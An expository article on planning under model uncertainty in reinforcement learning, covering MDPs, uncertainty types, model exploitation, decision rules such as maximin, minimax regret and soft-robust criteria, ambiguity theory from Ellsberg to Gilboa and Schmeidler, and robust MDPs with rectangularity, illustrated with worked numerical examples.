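# Conservative planning and posterior sampling under model uncertainty, and when they fail

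## Planning with a model that may be wrong

Planning under model uncertainty means choosing actions using a model, a description of how the world responds to them, that may be inaccurate. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller. The problem also arises in control engineering, where a controller has to steer a machine whose dynamics its designers know only roughly. Two families of methods address it. Conservative planning, also called pessimistic planning, picks the course of action that does best if the worst plausible model is true. Posterior sampling draws one model at random, with probabilities that reflect the data so far, and acts as if that model were true. Both have mathematical guarantees that depend on assumptions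 that can fail.

### States, actions and value

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states (such as a vehicle's position or a patient's condition), a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The model consists of $P$ and $r$.

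A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and its return is their discounted sum, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of the policy in a state is the return it yields on average from there:

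$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. No value can exceed this horizon. Many problems instead have episodes with a fixed number of steps, where the return is usually an undiscounted sum of rewards.

If the agent knows the model, finding the best policy is a matter of computation, and this computation is what the field means by planning. One classical method, value iteration, starts from any guess $Q(s,a)$ at how good each action is in each state and repeatedly replaces it with

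$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. This makes the computation easy for an MDP of modest size, where the main difficulty is knowing $P$ and $r$.

The simplest MDP is the bandit, which has only one state. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces a row of them, each with its own unknown average payout, and pulling one arm doesn't affect the next round. The only problem is to find the action with the highest average reward, so researchers often develop an idea for bandits before extending it to problems with many states.

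### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be unsure of what will happen for two reasons. If it knows that a coin is fair, it still cannot predict the next flip, and further flips will not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or chance. Suppose instead that the coin's bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the probability of heads on the next flip is again 1/2, because the possible biases average to 1/2. This 1/2 reflects ignorance of the coin, which is epistemic uncertainty. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is still 1/2 for the fair coin, but it has risen to 11/12 for the coin of unknown bias.

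The distinction makes no difference for a single bet that the agent must take, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often give this as a reason to do without it. It matters when the agent can decline the bet or act in order to learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" only for doubt about whether the right kind of model is under consideration. Planning researchers more often use it for doubt about which of the candidate models is true, and call the case in which none of them is true "misspecification".

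*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, fails unless it specifies the kind of data. In Young's construction, a hidden bit determines the outcome at one location, but all the training data come from another, where the outcomes are coin flips unrelated to the bit. More data from the second location would not reduce the agent's uncertainty about the bit, but a single observation at the first would reveal it. Real records can have the same limitation. If a hospital's doctors never gave a certain drug to patients with kidney disease, more years of the hospital's records will provide little evidence about how the drug would have affected them.

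### How planning finds a model's errors

The obvious approach is to fit the single best model to the data and plan as if it were accurate. This can work well when there is plenty of data on every state and action. But a fitted model overestimates the value of some policies and underestimates the value of others, and the planner compares a great many policies and picks the one with the highest predicted value. This selection favors overestimated policies, so the chosen policy's predicted value is likely to be too high even if the model's errors are as often low as high. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) called this problem planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*; it is now more commonly called model exploitation.

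In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict the motion of five simulated bodies, including a humanoid figure and a ball on a string that a cup has to catch. They then ran the same planner with the learned models and with the simulator itself, which served as the true model. On four of the five tasks, the learned models did almost as well as the true one. Even so, the planner for the ball task often tried to get the ball into the cup through the cup's bottom. The learned model handled this collision correctly when predicting ordinary motion, and the error appeared only when the planner searched for actions that would earn reward. The humanoid task failed, with plans in which the figure floated in midair. Across the tasks, the planner frequently overestimated future reward when using a learned model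 but rarely did so with the true model.

The humanoid failure partly reflects when the work was done, since Lutter and colleagues pointed to a system that had already modelled the figure with far more data and a different kind of network. Their finding about accuracy will probably last longer. Training the networks to predict longer stretches of motion kept lowering the average prediction error, but when the stretches became very long, the planner's reward fell on two of the tasks. A small region where the ball can slip through the cup in the model barely affects the average error over recorded motion, but a planner can exploit even one such region.

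*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal of ranking, in which policy $\pi$ has a higher value than $\pi'$ under the true model but a lower one under the learned model. The paper proves that such a pair exists for practically every imperfect model if the agent can choose from a continuous range of randomised policies. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and cases in which every policy has the same value. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not rule out such reversals.

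Reversals may be tiny, and the planner may never encounter them, so their existence alone is not very alarming. The paper's bound on their size is more useful. Suppose the learned transition probabilities for every state and action are wrong by at most 0.001 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound excludes reversals with value gaps above about 0.09 under both models, on a scale where values can reach 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it excludes only gaps above about 9, on a scale of 100. Making the horizon ten times as long therefore makes the worst possible reversal about a hundred times as large. The bound is tight, so a better proof cannot improve it. Real models may do much better than the worst case, but a small error per step does not guarantee small reversals over a long horizon.

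### A set of models, or probabilities over them

To allow for such errors, an agent has to consider more than one model. It can do this with an uncertainty set, which is the collection of models it treats as possible. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes the set that a fixed dataset leaves open. This set contains plausible models that agree with the data on the states and actions it covers but may differ greatly elsewhere. An uncertainty set includes or excludes each model without assigning weights.

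The alternative is a posterior. The agent starts with a prior, a probability $p(m)$ for each model $m$, and after seeing data $D$ revises it by Bayes' rule:

$$p(m \mid D) = \frac{p(m)\, p(D \mid m)}{p(D)}.$$

Bayesian updating shifts weight toward the models that made the data probable and away from the rest. The resulting posterior contains more information than a set of candidate models, but it also requires more from the agent. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a candidate to a set doesn't affect the others, whereas probabilities must add up to one, so an agent that knows nothing still has to commit to some weighting.

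Computing an exact posterior over neural networks is impractical, so designers usually use an ensemble instead. They train several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and treat them as equally probable models. The spread of the networks' predictions then serves as a measure of uncertainty, which Ni and colleagues calculate as the standard deviation. In one of their demonstrations, they trained an ensemble on data from only one arm of a two-armed bandit. The predictions varied about ten times as much for the unrecorded arm as for the recorded one, as one would hope.

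Young's results give reason for caution about treating an ensemble's disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, eight small networks learned to make predictions where the data could not settle the answer. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end because they had all converged on the same hedged prediction. Those networks were trained across many datasets, whereas the models planners use are closer to ones that fit a single dataset exactly. For linear models of that second kind, Young proves that disagreement away from the data depends on how widely the designer scattered the starting weights, and that it matches the true uncertainty only if that scatter matches the prior. Disagreement can thus be a reasonable warning sign, but its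 size has no fixed relation to the true uncertainty.

### Learning while acting, and learning from records

In online learning, the agent gathers its own data and must balance exploration (trying actions whose results it does not know) against exploitation (using the actions that look best so far). If it overrates an action, it will probably try the action and discover the mistake. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, perhaps the log of an earlier policy, and must choose a policy without testing it. An overrated action then stays overrated until deployment. Chen and colleagues point out that the dataset may not cover the states and actions that matter, and that a new policy will visit states and actions with different frequencies from the old one. An action with few records may also look best by luck.

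The usual yardstick for online learning is regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy for the true model. If the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, starting from state $s_1$, its regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \right),$$

where $V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy and both values refer to the true model. In a bandit this comes down to counting mistakes: if the best arm pays 0.7 on average and another pays 0.5, a hundred pulls of the worse arm cost 20. Offline, where the agent earns nothing while it learns, the corresponding measure is the gap $V^{*} - V^{\pi}$ for the policy it finally chooses.

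Regret in this form concerns one fixed true model, and a strong guarantee bounds it for every model in some class. Bayesian regret is instead an average, which Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, define as the expected regret when the true model is drawn at random from the prior. This average can be low even when regret in some worlds is very high. If an agent's regret is 10 in ninety-nine out of a hundred equally probable worlds and 1,000 in the last, its Bayesian regret is 19.9. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise cautions that an algorithm with a Bayesian guarantee may still learn slowly on particular hard MDPs. Even a bound that holds for every prior does not limit regret in every fixed model, because it assumes that the agent uses the same prior from which the true model was drawn. *Toward Efficient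 Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes it as standard to assume that the prior is well specified and that the true MDP is among those it allows.

### The possible responses

Suppose an agent has ten pulls on a bandit with two arms. The familiar arm always pays 0.5. The new arm pays either 1 on every pull, with probability 0.4, or nothing on every pull, with probability 0.6. The new arm's expected reward on the first pull is only 0.4, but the agent learns which kind of arm it is after one pull. If it pays, the agent stays with it and collects 10 in total. If not, the agent returns to the familiar arm and collects 4.5 from the nine remaining pulls. Trying the new arm first therefore yields 6.7 on average, compared with 5 for never trying it.

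A policy that takes full account of such gains is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected return under the posterior, including the value of what the agent will learn. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to state the problem as a larger MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which tracks the agent's current uncertainty along with the state of the world. This larger MDP is hard to solve. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of situations in a full search grows as the number of states raised to the power of the search depth, so ten states and ten steps give some ten billion situations. Most practical methods therefore settle for a policy that takes less computation to find.

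An agent can plan with the most probable model. In this example, the new arm gives no reward under that model, so the agent never tries it. Planning for the worst model it finds plausible leads to the same choice. The agent can instead maximise its average reward over the posterior, which means trying the new arm first if the average includes the value of learning. It can also sample a model from the posterior, follow the best policy for that model, and sample again after updating its beliefs. With this method, the agent tries the new arm first with probability 0.4. Or it can be optimistic and act on the most favourable plausible model, expecting either to collect the reward or to learn that the model was wrong.

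## Rules for choosing when the right model is unknown

An agent that has narrowed the possibilities to a few models still needs a rule for comparing policies across them. Suppose three models remain, A, B and C, with posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent must choose one of three policies and stick to it. The Bold policy does very well under A and B but disastrously under C. Cautious earns the same under every model, and Middle lies between the two. The table gives each policy's expected return under each model. These returns average over the randomness within each model, so the only uncertainty left is about which model is true.

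| Policy | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 8 | −20 | 6.4 | −20 | 24 |
| Middle | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 | 5 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that decision theorists generally agree against choosing dominated options. This rule can't narrow the choice among the three policies here, because none of them dominates another.

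### Averages, worst cases and regrets

Let $V_m(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under model $m$. The expected-value rule weights each model by its posterior probability and picks the policy with the highest average value, $\sum_m p(m \mid D)\, V_m(\pi)$. It chooses Bold, whose average value is 6.4.

When an agent plans with a single fitted model, the policy it chooses tends to do worse than predicted. Choosing the policy with the highest average return over the posterior already avoids this problem. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a policy does, on average, exactly as well as the agent predicts if the true model was drawn from the agent's prior. They also tried three methods on an MDP with five states, three actions and 100 recorded transitions. Policies planned with the observed frequencies consistently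 did worse than predicted. Merging the posterior into one averaged model reduced this bias slightly, and averaging the returns over the separate models removed it. Any further caution therefore needs another justification, such as doubt about the probabilities themselves.

Maximin picks the policy with the best worst case, $\max_\pi \min_m V_m(\pi)$, without using the probabilities. Here it picks Cautious, which guarantees 4. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. The same paper points out that the maximin choice can be the same whatever the data from a trial show. A conservative planner can avoid this by using the data to discard implausible models before looking for the worst one, but its choice then depends heavily on which models it discards.

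Minimax regret, which Savage suggested in the same year, compares each policy with the best one available under the same model:

$$\min_\pi \max_m \left[\max_{\pi'} V_m(\pi') - V_m(\pi)\right].$$

Under model C, the best available return is 4, so Bold's regret is 24. Middle's regrets are 2, 5 and 4. Its maximum of 5 is the lowest of the three policies, and it means Middle never falls more than 5 short of the best policy. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which applies the rule to MDPs with uncertain rewards, explains it as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an adversary then picks the reward function and rival policy that maximize the agent's regret. In the table, the adversary would answer Middle with model B and Bold, which earns 8 where Middle earns 3. The rule needs no probabilities. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in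 Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) requires only a sample of MDPs that adequately covers the possibilities.

Under this rule, however, adding an option that the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose we add a fourth policy, Contrarian, which pays 7 under C and −10 under A and B. Its largest regret is 20, so the agent would not choose it. But the best return under C is now 7 instead of 4, which raises Middle's largest regret to 7 while Cautious's stays at 6, so the agent switches from Middle to Cautious. This violates the condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that such violations are very widespread. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, and concludes that the violation is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule.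 There is still a practical difficulty, because a designer who lets a planner consider more policies may change how it ranks the old ones.

### Percentiles and mixtures

Between the average and the worst case lies the percentile criterion, which looks for the highest return that the agent can promise with a chosen level of confidence $\alpha$:

$$\max_{\pi,\, y} \; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{m \sim p(\cdot \mid D)}\left[V_m(\pi) \ge y\right] \ge \alpha.$$

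With $\alpha = 0.9$, the criterion selects Bold, which has a guarantee of 8 because only model C gives it less. The guarantees for Cautious and Middle are 4 and 3. At any higher confidence level, the guarantee must also hold under C, so the criterion selects Cautious. No value of $\alpha$ selects Middle. The size of Bold's loss under C doesn't affect the choice at $\alpha = 0.9$, so Bold would still be selected if it lost 2,000 instead of 20. Lobo and colleagues list this insensitivity to the worst outcomes among the criterion's faults, along with its insensitivity to average performance.

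The percentile criterion is also hard to compute. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof by Delage and Mannor that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Designers often approximate it by building an uncertainty set that contains most of the posterior probability and planning for the worst model in the set. The resulting plan can be much more cautious than they intended. In an example from *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an action has two outcomes with a reward of 0.25 and a third with a reward of −1. The bad outcome's posterior mean probability is about 0.04. In the worst model of a standard uncertainty set built for 80% confidence, that probability is 0.18, so the guaranteed return is only 0.025. Calculating the 80% guarantee directly from the posterior gives about 0.15,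 because the posterior leaves only about a 2% chance that the bad outcome's probability is as high as 0.18.

Lobo and colleagues prefer a soft-robust criterion, which mixes the average with a measure of poor performance:

$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_m(\pi)\right] + w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\left[V_m(\pi)\right].$$

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of the models. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the worst tenth for both Bold and Middle is exactly model C, so CVaR equals the worst-case return. Bold scores $6.4 - 26.4w$, Middle scores $5.7 - 5.7w$, and Cautious scores 4 for every $w$. The agent chooses Bold when $w$ is below about 0.03, Middle when $w$ is between that and about 0.30, and Cautious when $w$ is higher.

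These weights are easier to judge as probabilities. Lobo and colleagues prove that the soft-robust score equals the lowest average return over a limited range of probabilities for the models. In the table, a weight of $w$ has the same effect as raising the probability of C from 0.1 to $0.1 + 0.9w$ and shrinking the other two in proportion. The choice therefore switches from Bold to Middle when C's probability reaches about 0.13, and to Cautious when it reaches about 0.37. A posterior based on limited data could easily be wrong by three percentage points, so a little doubt about it justifies switching from Bold to Middle, whereas switching to Cautious requires suspecting an error of about 27 points.

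Unlike all these rules, posterior sampling draws one model from the posterior and plays the best policy for that model. Bold is best under A and B, and Cautious is best under C, so the agent plays Bold 90% of the time and Cautious 10%. It never plays Middle, which is not best under any model. These frequencies would stay the same if Bold lost 2,000 under C, because the method ignores how much worse the other policies are. Its average return of 6.16 is below Bold's 6.4, so sampling gains nothing in a single decision with no chance to learn.

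### The argument from unknown odds

The main argument for expected value comes from axioms. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* recounts Savage's 1954 proof that an agent whose choices satisfy certain reasonable-looking axioms must act as though it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is. The agent doesn't have to start with probabilities, since an observer can infer them from its bets. Much of the argument depends on the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that shared payment should not affect which bet the agent prefers.

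Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a situation in which many people violate Savage's axioms. Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random has the chosen colour. Within either urn, people typically do not mind which colour they bet on. But most prefer Urn II to Urn I when betting on red, and also when betting on black. Preferring Urn II for red implies judging red less probable in Urn I than in Urn II, and preferring it for black implies the same about black. These judgments are inconsistent, because the probabilities of red and black must add up to one in each urn.

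Ellsberg called such unknown odds "ambiguity". He argued that people who avoid it are not simply making mistakes, since many keep their preferences after thinking about the axioms. In his account, they act as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, though they do not expect it to happen. The soft-robust criterion does something similar when it raises C's probability from 0.10 to 0.13.

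The urns give only limited support to caution, because they show that reasonable people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, not that an agent should avoid unknown odds. A small minority preferred Urn I for both colours, which breaks Savage's axioms just as much. Ellsberg also acknowledged that the setting matters. If people can choose the colour as well as the urn, they can pick the colour by tossing a coin and win with probability 1/2 whatever Urn I contains.

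*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) turned the avoidance of ambiguity into a decision rule. It kept several standard axioms: the agent can rank all its options consistently, its preferences do not jump when the odds change slightly, and it never ranks one option below another if the first is at least as good in every state of the world. Two further axioms distinguish the theory from Savage's.

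Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two options must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. This is plausible because a mixture can be a hedge. For example, if a coin toss decides whether to bet on red or black from Urn I, the chance of winning no longer depends on the urn's contents. The other axiom, certainty-independence, weakens a standard requirement that mixing two options with the same third option should never change which one the agent prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state. An uncertain third option might hedge one of the two but not the other, which would be a good reason for the preference to change.

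They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks each option $f$ by

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_p\left[u(f)\right],$$

where $u$ is utility and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of priors. This rule is maxmin expected utility. Suppose that the agent's priors for Urn I put the probability of red anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and that utility is proportional to money. A bet on either colour is then worth \$40 in the worst case, compared with \$50 for the same bet on Urn II, which reproduces the majority's preferences.

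Suppose that, for the models in the table, the agent thinks C's probability lies between 0.05 and 0.2, with A always twice as probable as B. The lowest averages all occur when C's probability is 0.2. They are about 3.5 for Bold, 5.1 for Middle and 4 for Cautious, so the agent picks Middle. If the agent considers only the original posterior, the rule is the same as expected value and picks Bold. If the agent considers every possible weighting of the three models, the rule is the same as maximin and picks Cautious.

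*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing one option over another "objectively rational" if it has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's. With C's probability between 0.05 and 0.2, Middle beats Cautious under every prior, so an agent doesn't need to be pessimistic to prefer Middle. Bold beats Middle under some of the priors and loses under others, so the agent needs the worst-case rule only to choose between those two.

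Each step from the urns to the rule can be challenged. Ellsberg's minority would reject uncertainty aversion, and a defender of Savage would keep the stronger independence axiom. Other axioms lead to other rules. Stoye (2011) derives both the Bayesian rule and minimax rules within one framework, in which each model assigns probabilities to outcomes but the models themselves have no given probabilities. The theorem also does not specify which priors to include. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that the set can represent the possible distributions in a statistical problem, but a designer who interprets it this way needs separate evidence that it contains the true distribution.

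### Remote possibilities

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, criticised maximin, the worst-case rule that the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice relies on. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there. Dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay however unlikely a crash is, and the same reasoning would forbid anyone from ever crossing a street.

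Harsanyi objected that maximin violates continuity because it lets behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely event, however little probability the person gives it. If C's probability in the table falls from 0.1 to one in a billion, and A and B keep their relative weights, Bold's average return rises to about 9.3. Maximin still picks Cautious, giving up more than 5 points on average, and minimax regret still picks Middle. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable answers, but argued that this happens only where it does about as well as expected utility.

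One reply is that Harsanyi's example depends on a probability known to be low. Air travel has a long record, so any reasonable set of priors would allow only a tiny chance of a crash, and maxmin expected utility could recommend the Chicago job. In the table, the rule picks Bold whenever the highest probability the agent allows for C is below about 0.13. The objection therefore defeats maximin over everything imaginable, but not caution over a limited set of priors.

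The objection still applies to a planner that treats models as simply possible or impossible. Suppose it adds a model to its uncertainty set once the model's posterior probability exceeds 1%. When C's probability rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, the planner switches from Bold to Cautious, although the evidence has barely changed. The soft-robust criterion has no such threshold if $\alpha$ stays fixed. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a model with probability 0.001 can make up only a hundredth of the worst tenth, so its influence fades as it becomes less probable.

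An agent that rejects maximin can still be cautious. If Bold lost 100 under C instead of 20, its average return would be −1.6, and an agent maximizing expected value would choose Middle without giving the worst case extra weight. The size of a severe but well-understood loss can be enough to justify caution. The argument for giving the worst case extra weight is strongest when the agent cannot trust its probability for C.

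### Plans that do not survive new information

An agent with a set of priors has a further difficulty when it acts in stages. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, illustrate it with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green. Their agent thinks that between 15 and 45 are blue. It prefers a bet that wins on blue or green to one that wins on red or green, because the first has exactly 60 winning balls and the second may have as few as 45.

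Now suppose someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is green. If it is green, both bets win. If it is not, the agent may have to choose again, this time between blue and red. Updating each prior by Bayes' rule gives red a probability of at least 0.4 (30 balls out of 75) and blue at least 1/3 (15 out of 45). Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to the red-or-green bet it rejected at the start, even though it knew in advance that this news might come.

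The reversal happens because the payment on green was a hedge. Fewer blue balls means more green ones, so uncertainty about the number of blue balls did not matter while both colours won. Learning that the ball is not green removes the hedge. An expected-utility agent has a single prior, and Bayes' rule keeps its later choices consistent with its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe this property, dynamic consistency, as the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

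Epstein and Schneider restore consistency by enlarging the set of priors until it is rectangular. In a rectangular set, the agent can combine any of its beliefs about the next piece of news with any of its beliefs about what follows, even if the two come from different priors. For the urn, this means pairing any allowed probability of green with any allowed split between red and blue. The probability of red can then range from 0.2 to about 0.56, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case probability of blue or green drops to about 0.44, below the 0.5 for red or green. The agent therefore chooses red or green from the start, which makes it consistent but removes the preference for known odds that motivated the theory.

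They reply that the set in a decision rule need not list what the agent thinks possible, because it also reflects how the agent reasons backward from later choices. They also see no conflict in many ordinary dynamic problems, such as a random walk in which the agent is unsure of the probabilities for each next step. Many planning problems fit that description, and the standard algorithms for worst-case planning in MDPs rely on a similar assumption. It fits less well when one unknown fact affects many steps, as the number of blue balls does here.

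Hanany and Klibanoff offer a different repair, in which the agent updates only the priors that support its original plan. In this urn, after learning that the ball is not green, it could keep only the priors with at least 30 blue balls, so that blue would still look at least as good as red. The agent retains its preference for known odds, but its beliefs then depend on its earlier choices. If green had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red, and after the same news it would have kept the priors with at most 30 blue balls. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, rejects the dilemma and argues that the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly.

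The difficulty also depends on whether the agent can commit to a plan. Epstein and Schneider consider settings where an agent cannot fully commit to a future course of action. An agent that works out a complete policy in advance and follows it will bet on blue as planned, even if it would choose differently after recalculating. An agent that replans after every observation can undo its earlier choices unless its designer has adopted one of the repairs.

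## Planning for the worst plausible model

Applying the maximin rule to policies and models gives the robust MDP. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP but replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. The agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest $\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V_P^{\pi}(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the starting state.

Ou and Bi (*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, 2024) trace planning for the worst plausible model back to Satia and Lave in 1973. Early versions described the possible transition probabilities with linear constraints, which made planning slow and the policies very cautious. The modern form dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended value iteration to robust MDPs.

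### The robust Bellman equation

Robust value iteration adds one step to the ordinary method. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it searches the set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of allowed next-state probabilities for those that make the action worst, and only then compares the actions. The values it arrives at satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \right].$$

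Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 10, 5 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 6.5. If the set of plausible models allows up to 0.1 of the probability to move between outcomes, the worst case moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the average to 5.5. The planner uses 5.5, which also lowers the values of earlier states, so small amounts of pessimism accumulate. If the worst case lowers the value by 0.1 at every step, the total reduction is 1 with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, and 10 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

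The equation finds the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. The result is the true worst case only if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every combination of these separate choices. This property is called (s,a)-rectangularity and resembles the condition Epstein and Schneider imposed on sets of priors. Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an adversary called nature, who sees the state and the agent's action and then picks the probabilities, regardless of her picks for other states and actions.

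A weaker version, s-rectangularity, still lets nature choose separately in each state, but nature must fix the probabilities for all the actions in that state before seeing which one the agent takes. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature can put the prize behind whichever door the agent did not open, so the agent's guaranteed chance of winning is zero. Under s-rectangularity, nature has to place the prize first, so an agent that tosses a coin wins half the time. Ou and Bi note that s-rectangular sets generally lead to less conservative policies, and the best policy may have to randomise, as it does here.

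Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because the planner can work through the states one at a time. Each pass still multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary value iteration. Without rectangularity, nature's choice in one state limits its choices in others, so the planner has to consider whole models at once. Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that the general problem is NP-hard. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) state in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that it is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is convex, although convexity usually makes optimisation easier.

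Ou and Bi's proof shows why robust MDPs are hard to solve in general. It starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause becomes a state, and the unknown transitions represent the truth values of its variables. A variable must have the same value in every clause where it appears, so the uncertainty in different states is linked. A fast method for every robust MDP would therefore also solve satisfiability problems fast, and no known method does. If a variable could take a different value in each clause, the planner could handle the clauses one by one and the problem would be easy. Rectangularity makes the same simplification by treating the uncertainty in each state as independent, which can change the answer.

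### How rectangularity exaggerates danger

A traveller is planning a trip with two legs and does not know whether the wind is from the west or the east. A west wind makes leg 1 cost 10 and leg 2 cost 0, while an east wind does the reverse. A sheltered detour costs 12 in either wind.

| Route | West wind | East wind | True worst case | Rectangular worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 + 0 | 0 + 10 | 10 | 20 |
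| Detour | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A rectangular planner works backward from the destination. At the start of leg 2, the worst wind is from the east, so the planner computes a cost of 10. At the start of leg 1, the worst wind is from the west, which adds another 10. The planner takes the detour to avoid this total of 20, but no single wind can produce it. The direct route costs 10 whichever way the wind blows, so the detour, which costs 2 more in either wind, is a dominated choice. On a ten-leg trip where the wind can spoil any one leg but only one, the planner would compute a worst case of 100 when the true figure is still 10.

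One fix is to add more information to the state. If the state at the start of leg 2 records what leg 1 cost, the traveller knows the wind, and the robust Bellman equation gives the correct total of 10. This works well for one unknown fact with two possible values, but with many unknown facts the number of states grows so quickly that the planner loses the speed rectangularity was meant to provide.

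Lobo and colleagues describe the same loss of information in cancer treatment. A patient's early response to chemotherapy is evidence about later responses. A rectangular model in effect allows the patient's biology to change at every step, so a planner using it cannot learn from the early response. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. A robust planner treats the wind as an opponent that responds to the drone's policy, although the wind does not depend on that policy.

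The exaggeration always overstates the danger. Designers can replace a set that is not rectangular with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Lobo and colleagues show that the worst case over this larger set is a lower bound on the original one, so the agent's guarantee remains valid but may be much too low. They also show that the enlargement does not lower the guarantee if the models rank in the same order from best to worst in every state. In the example, the planner goes wrong because it combines dangers that cannot occur together. If the unknown were the wind's strength instead of its direction, a strong wind would be the worst case on both legs, and the planner would be right to add the two worst cases.

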